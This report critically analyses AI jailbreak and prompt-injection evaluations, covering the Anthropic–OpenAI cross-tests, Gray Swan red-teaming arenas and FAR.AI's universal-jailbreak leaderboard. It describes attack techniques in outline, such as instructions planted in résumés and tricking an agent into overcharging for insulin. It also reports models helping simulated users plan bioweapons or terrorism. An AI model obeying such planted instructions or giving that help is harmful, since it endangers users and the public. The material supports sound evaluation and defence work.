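In the last jailbreak test, the model had to tutor a maths student without revealing the answer, while the user tried to talk it into doing so. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 without reasoning, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's models accept a developer message in addition to a system message. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison. When OpenAI included it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Giving every model the same settings therefore understated how well OpenAI's models can do when a customer uses all the available controls.

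OpenAI reported that Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The tutoring test gives some support for this, but the StrongREJECT scores give very little because of the grading errors. OpenAI said it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models better and had different access to them.

#### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic mostly studied how models behave in long simulated conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, describes GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as much more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with serious harm, including developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks. Often the simulated user needed to do little more than ask. This serious finding is better evidence that the models lacked refusals than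 that their refusals were easy to bypass.

The summary lists several caveats. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which could have biased the results. Most tests gave models their tools in a text format that went against OpenAI's recommended practice, so the reasoning models may have done worse than they could have. Some tests also relied on prefill, which OpenAI's API doesn't offer to outside users.

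Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, even though the tool format would have put o3 at a disadvantage. That makes o3's good result more convincing than o4-mini's bad one, which the format may have contributed to.

### Rivals' scores in system cards

Anthropic's prompt injection charts use Gray Swan benchmarks. In 2025, the chart for Claude Opus 4.5 included GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, while rates for the rivals reached 92%. Anthropic later retired a Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had scored close to the maximum for several releases.

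Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, appears in two Anthropic cards: the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Gray Swan built the benchmark with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. Each percentage below is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
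|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,130 in 28 scenarios | 1,804 in 37 scenarios |
| Who wrote the attacks | Entrants in Gray Swan's public competitions | Entrants in Gray Swan's public competitions |
| Who ran the test | Apparently Anthropic for Claude; no tester named for rivals | Gray Swan |
| Claude's safeguards | No additional safeguards | Standard classifiers, which can pass a request to an older model; nothing specific to prompt injection |
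| Rivals' safeguards | Whatever their public services include | The same, as far as Anthropic knows |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Mythos 5 (July) and Fable 5 (September), the same model | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Best rival | 16.5% (Meta's Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

All models in both charts used reasoning. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled in September, but both the attacks and the safeguards had changed, so the increase doesn't show that the model got worse. For the same reason, one model's July score can't be fairly compared with another's September score.

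Charts from different companies also need to be compared with caution. GPT-5.6 Sol is at 20.0% in Anthropic's July chart but 27.0% in OpenAI's card for Astra. So although Astra's 8.5% looks slightly better than Gemini's 9.2%, it can't simply be added to either of Anthropic's charts.

The size of a lead also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In July, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded ten times as often as attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts. With a single attempt, the success rates were 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% for Opus 5, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Both ratios are accurate, so a publisher can choose the more flattering one.

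#### Attacks made for other models

Competition entrants write attacks for particular models, and those models usually do worse on the benchmark built from the attacks. In July, Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score wasn't directly comparable because entrants had attacked that model. In September, it left every model that had been in the competitions out of its comparison. This improves the comparison, although a model could still share weaknesses with an older one from the same company that entrants did attack.

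Nobody adapted the attacks in the chart to any of the models shown. Another test in the same system card shows how much this can matter. Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then tested models on those same scenarios. Attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 90.93% of the time, compared with 2.68% for an earlier version of the attacker. Anthropic points out that this test is unusually favorable to the attacker. It gives no rival's score on the test, so we don't know whether Claude would keep its lead against a stronger attacker.

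In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, Luna was the most robust of its three GPT-5.6 models and Sol the least, the reverse of their order in Gray Swan's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic's July chart of the Gray Swan results gives success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The differences between OpenAI's figures are small and could partly be chance.

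#### Different safeguards around each model

Anthropic's July chart compared Claude without extra safeguards to rivals that may have had some. If this biased the ranking, it probably did so against Claude. Anthropic deserves credit for testing Claude this way, but readers still can't tell how much of each rival's score comes from the model and how much from any added safeguards.

Safeguards can change a model's score a lot. In Anthropic's July test of browser agents, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% with the company's strongest ones. For Opus 5, the rates were 3.70% and zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero, which holds only with those safeguards on. That zero is not comparable to a rival's 20% on the Gray Swan benchmark, because both the test and the safeguards differ.

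VentureBeat reports that Meta's guardrails, which are separate from its models, cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. This is good evidence that the guardrails help on those tasks, but the lower rate doesn't apply to a business that runs one of Meta's open-weight models without them.

A safeguard can also make a model look less robust. Gray Swan's earlier coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, more than three times its rate against Opus 5. But Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier had sent 95% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, and none of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A developer testing a rival's model often can't see which model answered.

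Testers can get a model's settings wrong without noticing. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default in Anthropic's API had changed. Anthropic corrected the results in its September card. A similar mistake would probably be harder to notice in a test of a rival's model, because the developer running the test knows that model's defaults less well than the rival does.

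#### Prompt injection mistaken for jailbreaks

A large lead on prompt injection does not show that Claude is also the hardest model to misuse, because a model can become much harder to hijack without getting better at refusing harmful requests from its users. In the July card, injection attacks in coding with reasoning on succeeded 0.56% of the time against Opus 5, down from 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Yet the two models refused malicious coding requests from users at almost the same rate, 89.00% and 89.42%.

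### "Our most secure model yet"

Developers also make comparisons without giving any rival's score. VentureBeat notes that Google's card for Gemini 3 calls it "our most secure model yet" and describes improvements over earlier models, but doesn't give absolute attack success rates. Halving the attack success rate could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. Readers can easily miss that "our" limits the claim to Google's own models.

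Anthropic publishes many more numbers, but its superlatives still need careful reading. It called Opus 5 its "most robust Opus-class model" for coding and browser use, among other things. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of Claude models, did better in both tests when neither model had extra safeguards. Anthropic also called Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model", but the only other Fable model in the prompt injection results is Fable 5. The two were almost level in the coding test with the earlier attacker, at 9.26% and 9.70%.

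A claim that a model is the best is easier to check when the developer names the test. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Readers can look up that benchmark and see that Opus 5 later did slightly better in the July chart.

"Strongest safeguards to date" is harder to check. It could mean that the developer has added more layers, that the safeguards block more requests, or that attackers need more effort to get past them. Only the last is a claim about robustness. To support it, a developer could have equally skilled testers develop new attacks on the old and new safeguard stacks, with the same number of hours for each. Half the testers should start with the old stack and half with the new one, since what they learn on the first can help them attack the second. The developer would report how long the testers took to find jailbreaks,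 how much harmful help those jailbreaks unlocked, and how often each stack blocked harmless requests.

A developer that claims to have the strongest safeguards in the industry would need results from the same test on rivals' products. Even then, a new model with stronger safeguards could be more dangerous than the old one, because a jailbreak that is harder to find may give an attacker more capable help.

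### Why rivals are still useful testers

Despite these problems, developers are well placed to test each other's models because they have experienced red-teamers, many private tests and plenty of computing power. They also have a commercial reason to find weaknesses that a rival has missed or would rather not look for.

In the 2025 exercise, neither company seems to have published only the tests it won, though the same motive could lead a company to do so. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4. OpenAI reported that Claude led on conflicts between system and user instructions, and that most of Claude's apparent deficit on StrongREJECT came from OpenAI's own grader. Publishing together probably helped, since each company knew its rival could check what it said about the rival's models.

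When a developer publishes a comparison chart in a system card, it chooses the benchmark and the rival models, and the rival developers have no space to reply. Using a benchmark that Gray Swan built with two government bodies and several developers makes cherry-picking harder. Anthropic's warning about Gemini also shows that a developer can point out a bias in its own favour.

Testing each other's models also takes time, and the models change in the meantime. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which neither company had included in the exercise.

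## Public arenas where people attack models

In a public arena, anyone can sign up and try to make AI models misbehave, usually for prize money. The best known is Gray Swan Arena. Gray Swan counted 631 participants and 100,000 jailbreak attempts in its first contest, in autumn 2024. By December 2026 it had run 19 contests with 147 models and paid more than $1 million, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

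Many participants are hobbyists. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But a small minority do most of the red teaming. In one set of Arena figures on the tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers had broken any model. In another contest, the 50 most active of 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

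### How a contest works

The UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with AISI as its main sponsor. Participants chatted with AI agents that had simulated tools for tasks such as looking up medical records or deleting calendar events. They tried to elicit a specified behaviour from each agent, such as revealing another patient's records. Depending on the behaviour, they either wrote to the agent directly or planted text in something it would read, such as a résumé.

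Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists prizes totalling $171,800. Participants had to write every attack by hand, and they risked disqualification if they tried to identify the models, which had code names. A successful attack is called a "break".

| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | The most breaks, in a single wave or overall, with ties settled by speed |
| $45,000 | Every break, up to a limit, in equal shares |
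| $25,800 | Being first to break a model on every behaviour in a wave ($300 each) |
| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models refused |
| $5,000 | A newcomer's first break ($100 each for 50 people) |

On the main leaderboards, participants got credit only once for each combination of model and behaviour, so after breaking a model they had more to gain from moving on to the next one than from repeating the attack.

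Automated judges gave instant verdicts. For some behaviours, a program checked whether the agent had used a tool in the forbidden way. For others, three language models voted on whether the conversation met the criteria, and some needed both checks. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a human at AISI. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, joined as co-judge four days before the competition ended (Gray Swan, 2025).

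Appeals corrected only breaks that the judges had wrongly rejected, since nobody had a reason to challenge one they had wrongly accepted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the challenge, gives examples of wrongly accepted breaks. One agent was not allowed to speak French, so a participant had it repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times. Another break required an agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but the participant convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated and the price therefore fair. The paper doesn't estimate how common such cases were.

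### What the 2025 challenge found

Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models on 44 behaviours, which Gray Swan released in four waves. Gray Swan's published results (2025) add up to 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 chats, a success rate of 3.46%. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Breaks | Chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,918 | 118,905 | 1.61% |
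| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,380 | 57,382 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

Participants also broke every model on every behaviour, so Gray Swan could equally report a success rate of 100%. The 3.46% figure is the share of all attempts that worked, including beginners' attempts and first tries, and it is useful for comparing models that faced the same crowd. The 100% figure means that, for each model and behaviour, at least one of almost 2,000 participants succeeded within a month. This figure matters to a company whose product thousands of people will attack, but it can't show which model is safer.

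The leaderboard is the best evidence of what a single skilled attacker can do, which neither figure describes. The top five participants each had exactly 924 breaks. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, 968 combinations were possible, so each of the five broke at least 95% of them. Their identical scores suggest that they had run out of combinations that counted.

The success rates give a rough measure of effort. If every chat were an independent attempt, an attacker would need about 47 chats for an even chance of breaking Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, and about 10 for Llama 3.3 70B. The average participant made about 900 attempts in total, so needing 10 or 47 chats would not have stopped someone who cared about one particular behaviour.

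#### Ranking models from uneven attempts

Gray Swan ranks models by dividing breaks by chats. This is much better than counting breaks, which would have put o3 first because it joined late and few people had time to attack it. But the division doesn't correct for who attacked each model, or when. Participants had been practicing for weeks by the time o3 arrived, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Sampling error alone gives o3's rate a 95% interval of about 2.2% to 2.8%, which includes the rates of the four models nearest to it in the ranking.

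The scoring rules also affect the rates. Suppose an expert needs 10 chats to break a model and a novice needs 90. If both persist until they succeed, the attack success rate is two breaks in 100 chats, or 2%. If the novice gives up after 20 chats, the rate is one break in 30, or 3.3%. The model then looks less robust because the novice found it too hard to break and quit. Arenas could avoid much of this problem by reporting how many chats the most successful participants needed for their first break on each model.

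#### What counted as harm

The paper also reports an average success rate of 12.7%, which must be calculated from a subset of the chats, perhaps only the attacks that participants submitted for judging. By this measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and planted instructions 27.1%. A contest with a larger share of planted instructions would therefore have produced a higher average for the same models.

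Many of the behaviours broke rules that a business might give its agent, such as a price cap or a ban on doing students' homework for them. Others involved scams or malicious code. The challenge therefore provides little evidence about biological weapons, where developers put much of their effort, because a classifier built to detect questions about pathogens is not designed to flag a pharmacy agent that overcharges for insulin.

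### Attacks that carry over to other models

CAISI helped analyse a later Gray Swan competition, which covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

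Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 chats, or 3.2%. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded. The 12.8% rate partly measures how well participants judged their own attacks before submitting them.

The success rate per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. In the 2025 challenge, "every model broken" had meant that participants broke every model on every behaviour.

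After the competition, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them on all the models.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success when replayed on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
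| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks usually transferred from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. The 2025 challenge had shown a similar pattern. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The pattern could also be a selection effect, since only a strong attack beats Opus 4.5, and strong attacks tend to beat weaker models too.

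The 44% to 81% success rates are high given that attacks don't always work twice, even on the same model. When the researchers replayed attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally beaten, the success rates were only 50% or somewhat more. The Opus 4.5 attacks therefore worked on other models about as reliably as many attacks worked again on their original targets. However, there were only 44 Opus 4.5 attacks, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 15 percentage points.

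#### What this means for replayed attacks

When developers test a new model by replaying old attacks that beat weaker models, a good score is poor evidence of robustness. A test of only the 276 Qwen attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though people had broken that model in 13 scenarios. A bad score is much more informative, because a real attacker could replay the same attacks.

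Even the full set of 2,679 attacks over-represents attacks on weaker models. It includes 344 taken from successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from those on Opus 4.5, because far more attacks on Gemini had succeeded. The public set is even easier for closed models, because Gray Swan released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models. This was a responsible way to publish them, but a closed model's near-perfect score on the public set would mostly reflect how Gray Swan chose the attacks.

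Replayed attacks can still be a hard test when they are strong. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge and tried it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the challenge. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten.

### What participants could reach

Participants had about as much control as someone using a consumer app. They could write the user's messages or plant content for the agent to read, but they couldn't change the developer's instructions. Neither contest tested prefill, fine-tuning or access to the weights, so Llama 3.3 70B's 6.49% applies to a hosted agent, not to a downloaded copy. When Dziemian and colleagues write "prefill", they mean the conversation that the organisers scripted to come before the attack.

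The safeguards around the models are harder to pin down.

| Safeguard | 2025 challenge | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | On | On |
| Providers' classifiers | Not stated | Off, at the organisers' request, where providers normally used them |
| Account bans | Not stated | Not stated |

Account bans presumably didn't limit participants, since they had permission to attack the models and reached them through Gray Swan's platform. An ordinary customer who tried 900 times to break a model might well be banned.

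Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that every model on the public Arena is a "guardrailed" version. Private arenas, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements, sometimes use models without guardrails. His description of the public Arena seems to conflict with the later competition, in which the organisers had classifiers switched off. Gray Swan may have changed its practice since then, or Fredrikson may have been counting refusal training as a guardrail. Either way, readers can't treat an Arena score as a score for the full safeguard stack unless Gray Swan lists the layers that were on.

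Participants in the later competition also knew more than most real attackers, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The participants' extra knowledge supports that claim, but the success rates average over clumsy attempts as well as good ones, so a skilled attacker with the same knowledge would do better than the average.

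### Whether more capable models are more robust

The arena data give little support to the idea that models become harder to misuse as they get smarter. Davies plotted results from a Gray Swan competition against scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in GPQA score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success, which gives almost the same R² when squared. The two figures may come from the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

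The weak correlation of −0.31 is also compatible with a fairly strong link, because with only 13 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. Comparisons between individual models are more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In the 2025 challenge, GPT-4.5 did slightly worse than the much smaller GPT-4o.

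More reasoning didn't reliably protect models either. In 2025 it lowered the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.61% to 1.47%, but the rate against o3-mini rose from 4.23% to 4.75% at its high reasoning setting.

Within one company's range of models, capability and robustness can still rise together. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three. This fits Davies's view that robustness comes mainly from a developer's investment in classifiers and safety training. The later competition can support only the part about safety training, because the classifiers were off. A company choosing a model shouldn't assume that the most capable one is the hardest to attack.

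### Arenas in 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Success rates could therefore fall because models have improved or because fewer experts are attacking them. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 participants, but that total doesn't show which explanation is right, because a few dozen people can produce most of the results.

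A contest called Hazard Hunt ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models. On the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, success rates per attempt range from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't comparable with the 1.5% to 6.5% range in the 2025 challenge, because the models and tasks differ and the unit of counting may differ too. The 2025 results count chats, whereas elsewhere on the tracker Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt. If a participant breaks a model with the fifth message of a chat, that is one success in one chat but one in five messages.

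### Gray Swan's commercial interest

Gray Swan sells security services to the companies whose models it ranks and to businesses that use those models. Its *Latest News* lists an automated attack tool called Shade, a monitoring product called Cygnal and a $40 million funding round. A security company benefits when people believe that every model is vulnerable. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) presented the challenge for Gray Swan and stressed the 100% success rate. Zou also said there was one violation in every 25 chats, while the published results give one in 29.

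The contests also face pressure to make models look robust, because developers sponsor them and want their models to do well. In the May 2025 results, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models at the developers' request. None of the 15 named models came from Google DeepMind or Amazon, although both had models in the challenge. Anthropic proposed the later competition, and its model came first. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism less likely, and in 2025 AISI decided the final appeals.

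How the attacks are used afterwards may matter more. The 2025 rules included a promise to participants that Gray Swan didn't train its defences on their attacks. Gray Swan now describes Cygnal as trained on attacks that "reliably work against the latest frontier models". Both statements can be true if the attacks used to train Cygnal come from elsewhere, or if later contests had different terms.

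Sponsors of the 2025 challenge received the full set of attacks, and developers involved in the later competition received those on their own models and on open-weight ones. Developers can use this data to make their next models more robust, which is one of the main benefits of running an arena. But they also get practice against the kinds of attack that Gray Swan's participants favour, so any lead they have over other developers in the next contest may be smaller when they face attackers elsewhere.

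## Automated leaderboards

An automated leaderboard runs a prepared set of attacks on many models and ranks the models by the results. This is cheaper than recruiting a crowd, and every model faces the same attacks. But a prepared attack doesn't change when it fails, so the rankings better reflect how models hold up against attackers who reuse known methods than against skilled people who keep adjusting.

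### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which explains the method, defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain.

The test has 360 requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whoever asked. The rest are less technical but state a harmful aim. Language models wrote most of the requests, and outside experts reviewed the technical half. The experts agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous information often has legitimate uses.

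FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, which the paper calls variants. A program picked 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Trying all 1,500 on every request would take 540,000 conversations per model, so FAR.AI used three stages to discard weak variants early.

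| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

FAR.AI applied these thresholds separately for each model and domain. The small first stage probably discarded few good attacks, since a variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
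|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The advantage per variant was larger because the expert's pool was half the size. For Grok, 6.3% of the random-search variants were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the variants to any particular model, so an expert who focused on one model could probably do better still.

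A variant counts in this table even if it is universal in only one domain. Random search tended to find jailbreaks that worked in only one domain, and neither search found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. The technical results don't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a cheap attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested".

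FAR.AI also tested some older models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. In biology, it found ten in Grok 4.3, all from the expert's pool, and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out. On November 11, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described the July results, which include none of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

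### What the attacks could reach

FAR.AI sent its attacks through the developers' APIs and scored the text that came back. It tested only static attacks, without giving the models tools or having them work as agents. The results therefore don't show how well the models resist adaptive attackers or refuse to help with a long hacking operation.

The models mostly ran at high reasoning settings, which FAR.AI expects to make them harder to jailbreak. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium setting in the first stage, because they had done well in pilot tests. So the launch statement's "identical conditions" isn't quite accurate, but the difference should have made the two strongest models easier to break.

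The paper is less clear about which parts of the model's input the attacker could write. Its general catalogue of attacks lists the system prompt, earlier messages and tool definitions among the things a jailbreak can manipulate. In the test runs it describes, however, each variant arrives as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. The description of the runs is the better guide to what FAR.AI tested, so any invented persona or earlier conversation was presumably part of the user's message. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about attackers who control the system prompt, as API customers usually do.

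FAR.AI also sent each model the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the API blocked them before the model generated a reply. The table averages the two halves of the dataset.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
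| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and Grok had by far their highest blocking rates in biology, the only domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. In cyber, where their APIs blocked nothing at this point, it found universal jailbreaks for both. This suggests that screening requests helps a lot. But GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no such blocking in chemistry and still resisted every variant, so the model's own refusals or checks on its replies must have stopped those attacks.

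### How many jailbreaks the judge missed

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each reply was compliant, relevant and detailed enough to count as a success. To check the judge, five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand. The judge wrongly marked 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

The miss rate was 28.5% before the red-teamers rechecked the replies on which they and the judge had disagreed. They did this blind, which is good practice, but they didn't recheck the replies on which everyone had agreed, so the recheck could only lower the judge's error rates.

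The judge missed a quarter of the successes. If it made mistakes at the same rates on every variant, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold for counting as universal. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes and raised no false alarms. Under the same assumption, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67% and miss the threshold.

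The judge cannot be very unreliable on the strongest attacks, because FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Replies to strong attacks are probably more explicit and easier to recognise. Still, some variants that just missed the threshold were probably good enough to count, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are likely too low.

Missed jailbreaks are a less plausible explanation for the zeros. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second look, found no successful jailbreaks. This is reassuring about the two companies' safeguards, but FAR.AI didn't repeat the check on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

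A success also doesn't mean that the model gave correct instructions. FAR.AI checked that replies were specific and relevant, but it didn't test their accuracy or how much they would help an attacker.

### From jailbreaks to dollars

FAR.AI's best-known figures are the prices of finding a universal jailbreak: $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for the other two models. The first two are averages, equal to FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which implies that it spent about $3,700 and $5,000 respectively.

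The price for a single domain can be lower than the overall price, because each domain accounts for only part of the spending, while a jailbreak that works in three domains counts in all three. The launch statement, for example, gives a price of $24 for Grok in cyber alone.

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI can't calculate the cost per jailbreak by dividing by the number found, so it uses the "rule of three". A search that would find three jailbreaks on average has about a 5% chance of finding none, since e^−3 is about 0.05. When a search finds none, we can therefore be 95% confident that the average is less than three, and that the average cost per jailbreak is more than a third of the cost of the search. The paper's exact bound is $14,200, which would correspond to a search costing about $43,000.

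That bound comes from a more elaborate model of how an attacker would spend money. The attacker tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining variant on about 100 requests and stops at the first one that passes. The calculation also gives less weight to jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas.

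The table compares the simple averages with this attacker and with one who skips the eight-request screen. The ranges cover the four domains other than biology.

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Where FAR.AI found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 |
| Attacker who screens first | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Attacker who skips the screen | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | Over $14,200 |

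The models rank in the same order each time, but the gaps between them vary widely. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread compares $58 with $14,000. For an attacker who skips the screen, the bound is little more than twice Gemini's cost in cyber. Grok's weakest domain also depends on the method. Cyber is the cheapest of its four domains by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive for an attacker who screens first, at $206.

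FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for every combination of model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak, including biology for Claude, Grok and Gemini. The matching bounds for Claude and Grok mean only that neither search found one, so they don't show that the two models are equally robust in biology.

The bound is also the same with and without screening, although the paper's formula implies that screening should lower it. When almost every variant fails the screen, the attacker pays for about eight requests per variant instead of 103. Scaling $14,200 down by that ratio gives about $1,100. This would still be higher than any of the Grok or Gemini prices in the same row, so the ranking would not change, but the gap would be much smaller than in the headline result.

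Finally, the bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker will pay less. If finding a jailbreak cost $14,200 on average, about two in five attackers searching at random would find one for half that or less. All of these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### What finding nothing can establish

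If none of 1,000 random variants is a universal jailbreak for a model, then with 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of all possible variants are. This is because, if a share *p* of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's charts use a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, which gives an upper limit of 0.38%.

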